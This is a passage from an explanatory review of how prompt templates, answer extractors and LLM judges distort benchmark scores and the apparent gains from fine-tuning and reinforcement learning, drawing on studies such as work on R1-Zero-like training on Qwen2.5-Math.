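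The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret, though, because the two methods differed in both the output they scored and how they scored it. Rigid scoring used the probabilities of the options, while the judge read text the model had generated. If a new layout shifts the probabilities, the model has in a sense responded to the format, even if its written answer would have stayed the same. The rigid scorer may also have been a poor fit for some templates. Four of the twelve number the options instead of lettering them, and a scorer that kept comparing letters would drop to about chance on those.

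NarrativeQA and MATH make a fairer comparison, since both scorers grade written answers there. The judge helped a lot on NarrativeQA, where counting shared words penalizes a correct paraphrase. On MATH it changed almost nothing, because the rule-based program already recognized equivalent expressions. A good set of rules can therefore be enough without a language model judge.

Some sensitivity also remains when the scorer changes. Across all six benchmarks, the human graders found that 73% of questions had the same result with every template. The other 27% were right with some templates and wrong with others, and random sampling can't explain this because the models always chose their most likely next token. GPQA Diamond was the least consistent benchmark, with 52% of questions having the same result throughout. Such changes can cancel out in the average, as in Sadrieh's example of two templates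 that each score 50% but on different questions. The rankings on GPQA also remained unstable. The judge's correlation was 0.50 for the four open models and reached 0.90 only when the three commercial models were included.

### How accurate are extractors and judges?

Answer extractors do worst when models are free to reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni et al., 2025) compared several ways of reading multiple-choice answers with human annotation, using eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, three benchmarks and four prompt settings. Agreement between regular expressions (search patterns for text) and the human annotators was 97.9 out of 100 when the prompt imposed a fixed answer format, but fell to 84.3 when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. Agreement for xFinder, a small language model trained to pick out the final answer, fell less, from 98.4 to 89.7.

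The method used to extract answers can change a score enough to matter. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama-2 scored 37.7% when regular expressions extracted its answers and 43.7% when xFinder did. Requiring a strict answer format avoids the problem, but Molfese and colleagues found that it interferes with the model's reasoning. The prompts that make answers easiest to extract may therefore not produce the best answers.

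xFinder also makes systematic errors of its own. When a model's reasoning contradicts its final choice, or its reply gives several answers, a careful reader would say there is no valid answer. xFinder flagged only 1.9% of the contradictory replies and 10.9% of those with several answers. Sometimes it solved the question itself, which could credit the tested model with an answer it never gave.

Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers used in reinforcement learning, reports that at least 99% of the answers rule-based checkers accept are correct, but that they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites mathematically equal to the reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness*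 (2025) reports that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as the models being tested get stronger.

Judges tend to err in the other direction. On MATH-500, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The effect on a score follows from a short formula. If A is the true accuracy, a the share of wrong answers the scorer accepts and b the share of right answers it rejects, then

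measured score = a + (1 − a − b) × A

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% with each of two prompts. If an extractor accepts no wrong answers but rejects 5% of the right ones with one prompt and 25% with the other, the measured scores are 66.5% and 52.5%, a 14-point gap that comes entirely from the scoring.

If a model's true accuracy is 60% with one prompt and 80% with another, a judge with the MATH-500 error rates above would measure about 64% and 74%, halving the difference. A noisy judge can therefore make a model look more robust than it is, so low variance under a judge is weak evidence of robustness until someone has checked the judge.

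Hua and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.92 between the judge and the human majority. It fell to 0.67 on NarrativeQA, but the humans agreed with one another only slightly more there (0.69). The choice of judge still affected one result on ARC-Challenge, where the standard deviation of Gemini's scores was 2.0 points when Gemini was the judge and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini was.

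### The judge has a format too

A judge is a language model reading a prompt, so its verdicts can depend on how the evaluator asks for them. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) gives an example with two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma-3-12B rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked a yes-or-no question about whether they were similar.

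Feldhus and colleagues traced the internal connections behind such judgements in five open models. The rating and yes/no versions of a task shared a core of components in the middle and later layers, and separate components near the output turned the judgement into a number or a word. They conclude that the underlying judgement is fairly stable and that the last step, which differs by format, causes much of the inconsistency.

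The harness also has to extract the verdict from the judge's reply. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the harness couldn't parse about 24% of one judge's verdicts, because that judge's replies ran past a 4,096-token limit and the verdict came at the end. The other judge had almost no such failures. The remedy was to make the judges reply in a fixed data structure with a field for the verdict.

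### Answer matching instead of multiple choice

Another way to avoid trouble with option letters is to remove the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, give the model only the question, let it write an answer, and have a second model decide whether this matches the reference answer. They call this *answer matching*. The second model only has to check whether the two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question, not whether either is true. Hua and colleagues' judge also had the reference answer, which probably helps explain why it agreed so well with people.

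On the hardest MATH problems, a rule-based checker can supply the ground truth. Chandak and colleagues measured each method's agreement with it using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
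| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Comparing the probabilities of unseen options | 0.07 |

Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but it often credited the model on different questions. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that a scorer works. Most of the errors in ordinary multiple-choice scoring came from giving credit for questions the model couldn't answer without seeing the options. The options contain many clues to the answer. A small model fine-tuned on the options alone, without the questions, scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%.

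People graded the replies of four frontier models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two benchmarks with answers in ordinary language. Recent matchers agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Matching also cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer replies when they have options to work through.

Answer matching removes the labels, brackets and order of the options, which evaluators can otherwise vary. But it also changes the task, so a lower score doesn't mean that the multiple-choice answers were scored incorrectly. Many questions make no sense without their options, and Chandak and colleagues excluded more than half by keeping only those with a specific, unique answer. Their experiments measure agreement with correct grading, not how much the method reduces the spread in scores across prompts.

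### Is sensitivity mostly an artifact?

The clearest support for Hua and colleagues' claim comes from an experiment that rescored saved replies. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave five small chat models ARC-Challenge questions and scored only the first character of each reply. Average accuracy was 79.6% over four ordinary prompts but 14.2% with a prompt that asked for reasoning, because those replies began with words such as "Let" or "First". Searching the same replies for a final answer with a regular expression raised accuracy to 75.5%. Adding "Final answer:" to the saved reasoning and letting the model produce one letter raised it to 80.8%, so nearly all of the 65-point drop came from the scorer.

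Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, make the same separation across eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They distinguish re-scoring, which applies a new scoring rule to stored outputs, from re-generation, which runs the model again with a new prompt. Changing the extraction rule raised one model's score from 0.3% to 80.0%, but the median change among affected models was 1.3 points. Changing the prompt while keeping the same extraction rule moved scores by up to 40 points, with a median of 7.

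Of these two changes, the extraction rule had the larger maximum effect, while the prompt had the larger effect on a typical model. However, the two sets of figures come from different tasks. The 7 points also aren't purely a change in the models' answers, even though the scorer was fixed. In the prompt experiment, the extractor read only the last line of each reply, so a model that identified the right attack techniques in its reasoning but left them off that line got no credit for them.

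Berriche and colleagues also found failures in which the model never answered. One benchmark limited output to five tokens, below the minimum for the service running GPT-5.4, so every request failed. The model still scored 0.3% because letters in the error messages happened to match the correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

Hua and colleagues are probably right about the case they studied most closely, paraphrased multiple-choice prompts given to chat models. But their templates don't cover everything that evaluators change. Examples that give answers without reasoning, for instance, can lead a model to skip its own reasoning, as the *DeepSEA* results suggested, and a better extractor can't recover reasoning that the model never did. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on how AI systems recommend brands, similarly objects that a change of wording can alter the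 form of an answer, its content, or both. A paraphrase can also change the request itself, for example by adding "for a small nonprofit", which ought to change a recommendation.

A pure formatting failure can still matter. If a program expects one of five permitted actions and the model describes a sensible action in its own words, the program can't use the reply. Someone choosing a model for that program should count this as a failure, but someone measuring what the model knows about cybersecurity should not. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks set out to test whether models follow an output format. Reporting both a strict and a lenient score covers both uses.

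### A two-way test

Anyone with access to the model's outputs can separate the two causes by varying the scorer and the prompt in turn.

1. Run the model on the same questions with both prompts and save every complete reply. Raise the output limit if replies are being cut off, because no scorer can recover an answer that isn't there.
2. Hold the outputs fixed and change the scorer. Score the saved replies with the original extractor and with a more flexible one, or with a judge that has the reference answers. Read a sample by hand, especially where the scorers disagree, to find out which is right.
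3. Hold the more accurate scorer fixed and change the prompt. Compare the results question by question as well as on average.

Here is an invented example:

| | Original extractor | Checked scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 70% | 72% |
| Prompt 2 | 45% | 68% |

The score drops 25 points from prompt 1 to prompt 2 with the original extractor and 4 points with the checked scorer. The 4-point drop is the estimate of how much the model's answers got worse. The other 21 points come from the extractor, which missed correct answers worth 2 points with prompt 1 and 23 points with prompt 2.

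A drop as small as 4 points may still be due to chance. If the model samples its replies at random, running prompt 1 twice shows how much scores move when the prompt stays the same. If the checked scorer is a judge, its instructions should also be tested with different wording, as *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) recommends. The judge scores the same saved replies under the reworded instructions to see whether its verdicts change.

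Scores based on option probabilities leave no reply to reread, so the evaluator has to generate written answers to the same prompts and compare the two methods on each question. Where the two methods disagree, the cause could be either the scoring or a real difference between the option the model ranks highest and the one it would write down. Berriche and colleagues found large gaps in both directions on one benchmark. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by option probabilities and 45.7% from its written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%.

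## When does a change of format reorder methods?

A change of format can reorder two fine-tuning methods only if it changes their scores by different amounts. If it lowers every model's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same. Knowing how much scores change in general is therefore not enough to choose between methods.

### What cancels and what doesn't

A simple model separates the two cases. Write the score of method m in format f as

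score(m, f) = μ + a(m) + b(f) + c(m, f) + e

Here μ is the mean over all methods and formats. The method effect a(m) is how far method m lies above or below that mean, and the format effect b(f) is how much easier or harder format f is for every method. The interaction c(m, f) is the extra amount method m gains or loses in format f. The noise e is whatever changes from one run to the next.

Now compare methods A and B in the same format:

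score(A, f) − score(B, f) = [a(A) − a(B)] + [c(A, f) − c(B, f)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

The format effect cancels out, so its size doesn't affect the comparison, but the interaction remains. A model's spread across formats includes both, so a large spread alone is not evidence that rankings are unstable.

Suppose A is truly 2 points better than B, and each method's interaction is normally distributed across formats with a standard deviation of 3 points, independently of the other's. Variances add, so the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 points. B scores higher when a format shifts the difference by more than 2 points in its favour, which is 2/4.24 = 0.47 standard deviations. About 32% of formats do this, even without noise. The true gap would have to be about 7 points for a randomly chosen format to give the wrong order only 5% of the time.

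Repeating the test in the same format reduces only the error that comes from noise between runs. If that noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, which is realistic for a test with 30 questions, one run of each method gives the wrong order about 40% of the time. Averaging ten runs lowers this to 34%, and no number of runs can bring it below 32%. Reducing it further requires averaging over several formats.

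The 32% risk of reordering assumes that the two interactions are independent. Two methods applied to the same base model with the same template may respond similarly to a new format. If their interactions have a correlation of 0.5, the risk falls to 25%. A base model and its post-trained version have less in common, since only the post-trained version has a native format.

The scorer can also create an interaction by misreading one model's answers more often than another's. Such misreading probably explains much of the disagreement between templates that Hua and colleagues removed on ARC-Challenge by switching to a judge.

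### Rankings across paraphrases and templates

Early evidence came from rankings of different models. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the faulty paraphrases by hand, which left about 200 per task. They then tested up to 16 instruction-tuned models on 100 questions per task with every paraphrase. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models rank identically under every paraphrase and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on fifteen harder reasoning tasks.

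The model T0pp ranked first out of 11 on one reasoning task and ninth after the prompt was paraphrased. But the 175 paraphrases make more than 15,000 pairs, and this is one of the worst reversals among them. With only 100 questions behind each score, chance would also produce some large swaps. W is a fairer summary because it uses all the paraphrases, and it suggests that the rankings were unstable on the simple tasks and fairly stable on the harder ones.

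*Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) shows more clearly how the interaction works. Diffusion language models start from a reply made entirely of blanks and fill them in over a series of steps. Filling one blank per step is slow, so researchers have developed faster decoding methods that fill several at once or reuse earlier computations. The paper compares six of these with the slow method on the same trained model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The table shows two of the six on GSM8K's arithmetic problems.

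| Template | Slow method, accuracy | Elastic-Cache minus slow method | dKV-Cache-Decode minus slow method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.3% | −0.2 | −4.4 |
| 2 | 74.6% | −0.8 | −5.2 |
| 3 | 71.7% | +0.5 | −4.8 |
| 4 | 76.4% | −0.4 | −3.4 |
| 5 | 75.0% | +1.9 | −2.4 |
| 6 | 76.9% | −0.5 | −3.0 |

The slow method's score varies by 5.6 points across templates, but most of that is a format effect that the other methods share. Its differences from dKV-Cache-Decode and Elastic-Cache each have a standard deviation of only about 1 point. This is too little to change the order for dKV-Cache-Decode, which scores 3.8 points lower than the slow method on average. Elastic-Cache is level with the slow method on average, so which of the two scores higher depends on the template.

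Changing the template therefore reverses some comparisons between decoding methods, mostly where the methods score similarly. Zhang and colleagues measure the agreement between templates with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of methods in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It averaged 0.54 for this model and 0.50 for a second one, so roughly a quarter of the pairs swapped places from one template to another. Many of these swaps involve differences small enough to be chance, such as Elastic-Cache's lead of about six questions with template 3.

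The number of worked examples had a similar effect. With two examples in the prompt, the slow method beat all six faster ones, but with four examples it lost to four of them. A paper that tested only with four examples could have concluded that faster decoding does not reduce accuracy.

The format effect cancels only if both methods use the same format. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a fast setting scored 74% with one prompt, while the slow method scored 68% with a different prompt that meant the same thing. A reader who found these scores in separate papers would credit the fast setting with 6 points that came from the prompt. Published GSM8K scores for LLaDA-8B-Instruct differ by up to 9 points between papers that used the same decoding method and generation settings, so this mistake is a real risk.

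### Base models against their chat versions

The reported gain from post-training compares two methods, one of which is no post-training. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models, including four base models and their chat or instruct versions. It ran every model on more than twenty variations of MMLU, nearly all scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options.

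Small changes of wording had almost no effect on the ranking. Removing the subject's name from the instruction reversed the order of one of the 55 pairs of models, and ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:" reversed two. Replacing the option letters with common symbols, such as a hash or an at sign, reversed 11. Models moved furthest in the ranking when the right answer was always in the same position. With every right answer at B, Llama-2-7B-chat rose from tenth place to second, because it tends to choose B.

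The table gives the reported gain, in points, under five of the variations. In the last, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the harness compares the probabilities of their full text.

| Base model | Letters, no examples | Letters, five examples | Common symbols | Rare symbols | Options not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +4.6 | +1.3 | +14.8 | +13.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | +1.0 | −1.5 | +7.0 | +7.2 | −0.2 |
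| Llama-2-70B | −4.3 | −5.6 | +1.1 | −5.6 | −2.4 |
| Mistral-7B | −6.1 | −8.4 | +5.2 | −4.3 | −2.2 |

With about 14,000 questions, differences of more than about 1 point are unlikely to be sampling error, so the order clearly reverses for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B. Post-training seems to lower Mistral-7B's score by 6 points when the options are labeled with letters and to raise it by 5 when they are labeled with common symbols, because the symbols lowered the base model's score by 16.9 points and the instruct model's by only 5.6. The switch didn't change either model's knowledge of the subjects, so either the instruct model was better at linking an unfamiliar label to an answer, or the switch distorted its option probabilities less.

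These models are old, the scoring method is now rare for chat models, and evaluators seldom label options with symbols. The column with five examples is more worrying because evaluators do vary the number of examples. Going from no examples to five made the gain smaller or the loss larger for all four pairs, and turned Llama-2-13B's small gain into a small loss.

The order can also stay the same when the format changes. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) compared base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 in four sizes on RewardBench, a collection of prompts each paired with a better and a worse response. It measured how often each model gave the better response a higher average log-probability per token. Li ran the 5,120 pairs once with a plain prompt and once with Qwen's chat template.

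| Size | Plain prompt: base | Plain prompt: instruct | Chat template: base | Chat template: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 61.5% | 62.5% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 67.2% | 66.8% | 68.3% |
| 3B | 69.3% | 72.3% | 68.9% | 77.2% |
| 7B | 72.6% | 77.1% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

The instruct model led its base model at every size in both formats. With the plain prompt, the leads at 0.5B and 1.5B are small enough to be due to chance, and Li gives no error margins for the template, so the evidence for a stable order is much stronger at 3B and 7B. The models did not generate answers in this test, so truncation and failed extraction could not have caused reversals.

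The template changed the base models' scores by at most 0.6 points but raised the 3B instruct model's score by 4.9, so its reported gain over the 3B base model grew from 3.0 points to 8.3. The 3B instruct model was also level with the 7B base model when both used the plain prompt, but 4 points ahead when both used the template.

### Fine-tuned versions of one base model

Very few studies test several fine-tuned versions of one base model in several formats each, although this comparison matters most for choosing a training method. Five of Mizrahi and colleagues' models happen to allow it, because different teams made them by instruction tuning LLaMA-13B on different data. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in points, after two small edits to the instructions of the simple language tasks.

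| Fine-tuned version of LLaMA-13B | Adding "Q:" | Replacing "lacks" with "omits" |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0 | −11 |
| Vicuna | −1 | +7 |
| Airoboros | −34 | −2 |
| Nous-Hermes | −20 | +27 |
| UltraLM | −29 | +32 |

The numbers in an edit's column differ by more than 30 points, but they would be about the same if the edit had only a format effect. The interaction between instruction data and wording was therefore far larger than the 3 points in the worked example. However, the LLaMA-based models scored below 5% on many of the paraphrases, and scores that low can't fall much further. Alpaca and Vicuna may therefore have been failing before the edit rather than robust to it.

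*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used survey-style questions with numbered answers to compare the values expressed by models trained on different mixtures of text. It then retested the same models with four other templates. The main finding, that post-training amplifies certain values, still appeared with several of them. But when the answers were listed in reverse order, the effect of the mixture on the agreement score mostly changed direction, so a mixture that had seemed to raise agreement now seemed to lower it. This may be because the models had partly learned which number to choose, regardless of the answer next to it.

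The format used to test the untrained model can also decide whether a method appears to help. Celik and colleagues measured a score of 0.31 for Gemma 3 12B in the Alpaca format and 0.21 in its native format, so a fine-tuned model that scored 0.26 would look like a failure against the first baseline and a success against the second. The researchers used the higher score as the baseline for their own method because it was harder to beat.

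Sadrieh made the most controlled comparison of fine-tuning methods, scoring each over many templates. The thesis compares template mixing, gradient merging, PPCL and CoIN. PPCL penalizes differences in the model's output probabilities between phrasings of the same question, and CoIN trains the model to give such phrasings similar internal representations. Neither PPCL's nor CoIN's benefits carried over reliably from the training tasks to new ones. Template mixing had the highest average scores and gradient merging was the most consistent in the small models, so the best method depended on the goal. Sadrieh measured interactions between templates and individual questions, which partly average out over a long test and so don't necessarily reorder the methods.

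### Format beside seeds, temperature and hardware

Format is only one of the factors that can distort a comparison. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) varied several of them on nine reasoning models. Six have 1.5 billion parameters: DeepSeek-R1-Distill, trained by SFT on a much larger model's written reasoning, and five models that other teams made by training it further with reinforcement learning. The other three have 7 billion parameters and were trained by SFT on the same kind of reasoning. The tests were MATH-500 and two small sets of competition problems, AIME'24 (30 problems) and AMC'23 (40).

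| What changed | Effect on a model's score |
|---|---|
| Random seed, 20 runs | Up to 15 points on AIME'24, up to 13 on AMC'23 |
| Temperature, which controls how random the sampling is | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens from sampling | Up to 8 points |
| Computing cluster, five in all | Up to 8 points on AIME'24 |
| Evaluation software, two programs | 0 points for one model, 4.5 for another |
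| Prompt format, three versions | Lower scores without the chat template |

Most of these effects are the largest observed, not typical ones, and their causes overlap. The cluster results are averages over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. At that level of variation, the best and worst of five identical clusters would differ by nearly 4 points by chance, so the hardware probably accounts for only part of the 8-point gap.

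In the prompt-format experiment, each model received the problems with a mathematics instruction inside its native template, with the template alone, or as bare text. The template with the instruction worked best and bare text worked worst, especially for the instruction-tuned models. Hochlehnert and colleagues show this only in a graph and don't say whether the order of the models changed, so it is hard to rank format against the other causes. On a test of 30 problems, however, the seed alone can easily hide a format effect of several points. Hochlehnert and colleagues also cite evidence that base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better with no template at all. If so, removing the template helps the starting model and hurts the trained one, which distorts the reported gain. The next section examines whether this inflated the published gains from reinforcement learning on Qwen models.

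Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested a larger group of published models under stricter conditions. They gave each model its appropriate template and best sampling settings, and ran the small tests with ten seeds. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Starting point | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
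| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | Starting point | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Open Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Developer's own post-training | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% |
| OpenThinker | SFT, starting from the instruct model | 30.5% | 26.0% | 88.3% |

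Hochlehnert and colleagues judge reinforcement learning much less favourably than the original papers did. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues could not reproduce any of them. Among the models trained from R1-Distill, they accept only DeepScaleR's improvement as robust, though FastCuRL's scores are so close that the distinction looks somewhat arbitrary. Reinforcement learning produced real gains when applied to base models, but the resulting models were still usually worse than the instruct versions released by the base models' developers, with Open Reasoner-Zero as the main exception. SFT on the reasoning of larger models gave large gains that also held up on AIME'25, a newer set of problems.

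This revision can't be attributed to format alone, because seeds, sampling settings and answer matching also changed. The retest used only one format per model, so we don't know whether the methods would rank differently under another format. The comparison between reinforcement learning and SFT is also uneven. OpenThinker started from a model that already followed instructions and was trained on solutions written by a far stronger model, whereas Open Reasoner-Zero started from a base model and was trained on its own attempts.

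## Were reinforcement learning gains measured against badly prompted baselines?

In the first half of 2025, many research groups copied the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without SFT first. A popular starting point was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba's Qwen team had pretrained heavily on mathematics. Several groups reported gains of more than 20 points on MATH-500. But this base model's score depends heavily on the prompt, and the usual chat template lowers it. In one well-documented training run, about half of the apparent gain disappears when the base model gets a better prompt.

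### One base model, four starting scores

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three templates:

- The R1 template, which DeepSeek wrote for R1-Zero, is plain text. It describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons and then answers, asks for tags around each part, and ends with the tag that opens the reasoning.
- The Qwen-Math template is a chat template with special tokens. Its system message asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box.
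- "No template" is the bare question.

Liu and colleagues also tried the usual prompt for base models, with four worked examples. The five benchmarks were AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva Math (university-level problems) and OlympiadBench. The model always chose its most likely next token and could write up to 3,000 tokens. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning with the Qwen-Math template, which brought its average to 51.4%. The last column of the table gives the gain measured from each starting score.

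| Prompt for the base model | AIME | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | Olympiad | Average | Gain to 51.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | +51.4 |
| Four examples | 3.3 | 22.5 | 61.6 | 10.7 | 20.9 | 23.8 | +27.6 |
| Qwen-Math template | 16.7 | 38.6 | 50.6 | 9.9 | 16.6 | 26.5 | +24.9 |
| No template | 20.0 | 45.8 | 69.0 | 21.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 | +13.2 |
| After training | 43.3 | 62.7 | 80.0 | 30.1 | 41.0 | 51.4 | |

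(The paper prints 0.2 for AIME without a template. Its average of 38.2 is correct only if that figure is a fraction, so the table has 20.0.)

Comparing the base and trained models with the same prompt can still overstate the gain from training if that prompt lowers the base model's score. With the Qwen-Math template for both models, the gain is 24.9 points. But the base model scores 11.7 points higher without the template, so 47% of that gain can be achieved without training. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B shows the same pattern. It reaches 42.1% after training, which is 17.9 points above its base score with the template and 9.0 points above its base score without it.

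The remaining 13.2-point gain is also less certain than it looks, because it depends partly on AIME, where each model was run only once and the trained model solved 13 of the 30 problems against the base model's 6. On the other four benchmarks, the trained model scores an average of 10.8 points higher than the base model given the bare question, and 24.5 points higher than the base model given the Qwen-Math template.

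The same weights solve 69% of MATH-500 without the R1 template, so the score of zero with it can't reflect a lack of mathematical ability. Either the model wrote no answer or the scorer missed what it wrote, and Liu and colleagues don't distinguish between the two.

A low baseline doesn't change the ranking of training methods that start from the same model. SimpleRL-Zero and PRIME-Zero, two other reinforcement learning recipes for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 46.6% and 48.0% on the same tests, below the 51.4% of the model from Liu and colleagues, whichever baseline one subtracts. The ranking can be wrong when readers compare gains from papers that use different baselines. PRIME-Zero gains 24.2 points over the base model's score with four examples in the prompt, while the better model from Liu and colleagues gains only 13.2 over the base model's score with the question alone.

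### Why the bare question suits Qwen

Liu and colleagues tested how often base models answer a question instead of continuing its text. They gave several models 500 MATH problems and asked GPT-4o-mini whether each reply tried to answer. The Llama and DeepSeek models tried more often with the R1 template than with none. The Qwen2.5 models did best with no template, answering every time.

Their explanation is a hypothesis about pretraining. The Qwen team had included question-and-answer pairs from chat data in the pretraining of Qwen2.5-Math. If it joined each question q to its answer o as one continuous text, training would have maximised

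log p(q, o) = log p(q) + log p(o | q)

The second term is the quantity that SFT maximises, but with the bare question q instead of the templated question T(q). On this account, Qwen2.5-Math has in effect already gone through a kind of SFT, and the bare question is close to its native format. Adding a chat template then moves the input away from that format, as a wrong template does for a chat model.

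Liu and colleagues couldn't inspect Qwen's training data, but they imitated the suspected procedure on a different model. They took Llama-3.2-3B and an existing version further pretrained on mathematical text, then trained that version on joined questions and answers to make a third. They then applied reinforcement learning with the R1 template to all three.

| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Average before | Average after |
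|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| With mathematical text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| With joined questions and answers as well | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The joined text produced the highest final score and a starting score near zero, much like Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the R1 template. This fits the hypothesis. But Liu and colleagues don't report a score for the third version without a template, so we can't tell how much of its 20-point gain was recovered ability.

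### Ability that the template hides

If a template keeps a model from using an ability it already has, much of the reinforcement learning done with that template may go into recovering that ability. Liu and colleagues tested this by running the same training on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the R1 template, the Qwen-Math template and no template. The model's starting scores were 7.9%, 24.2% and 33.1%, respectively. With a suitable set of training questions, all three versions ended at around 40%, so the apparent gains were about 32, 16 and 7 points.

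"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" concludes that templates destroy the base model's ability and that reinforcement learning then rebuilds it. "Destroy" is a little strong, because a template changes no weights and the score returns when the evaluator removes it. Researchers should still be more cautious about crediting large gains to reinforcement learning alone.

The template also changed which training questions seemed to work. With the R1 template, a model trained on a narrow set of questions stopped improving at a lower accuracy, so broad coverage looked important. With the Qwen-Math template, the best results came from training on GSM8K's school arithmetic questions, which nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder tests. School arithmetic is unlikely to teach competition mathematics, so the training probably strengthened reasoning the model could already do. A study of training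 data that used only one of these templates could reach the wrong general conclusion about coverage.

### The same check on MATH-500

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a similar template effect while investigating a surprising result from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards had raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers.

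Before explaining this result, Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured the baseline with and without Qwen's official chat template. The table also lists how much the developer's own instruct version of each model gains over the base model.

| Model | No template | Official template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| *Gain* | *+11.4* | *+31.6* |
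| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| *Gain* | *+5.2* | *+32.2* |

The template hardly changes the instruct models' scores but lowers the base models' scores by 22 and 28 points. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, post-training appears to help six times as much on this benchmark with the template as without it.

They repeated the training with random and other false rewards and plotted the base model's score without a template on the same graph. They conclude that the apparent gains mostly reflect adaptation to the template and "merely converge" to that score. By this reading, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score no more than removing the template would have.

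### Contamination is a different problem

*Reasoning or Memorization?* is mainly about contamination, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, without a template, and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without being given the full question. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems in a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which was too recent to be in Qwen2.5's training data.

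A template lowers the score before training, while contamination can raise scores both before and after training, so fixing the prompt does not correct for contamination. The base model's 72.2% is the better measure of what it can output on MATH-500, but an unknown part of that score probably comes from recall.

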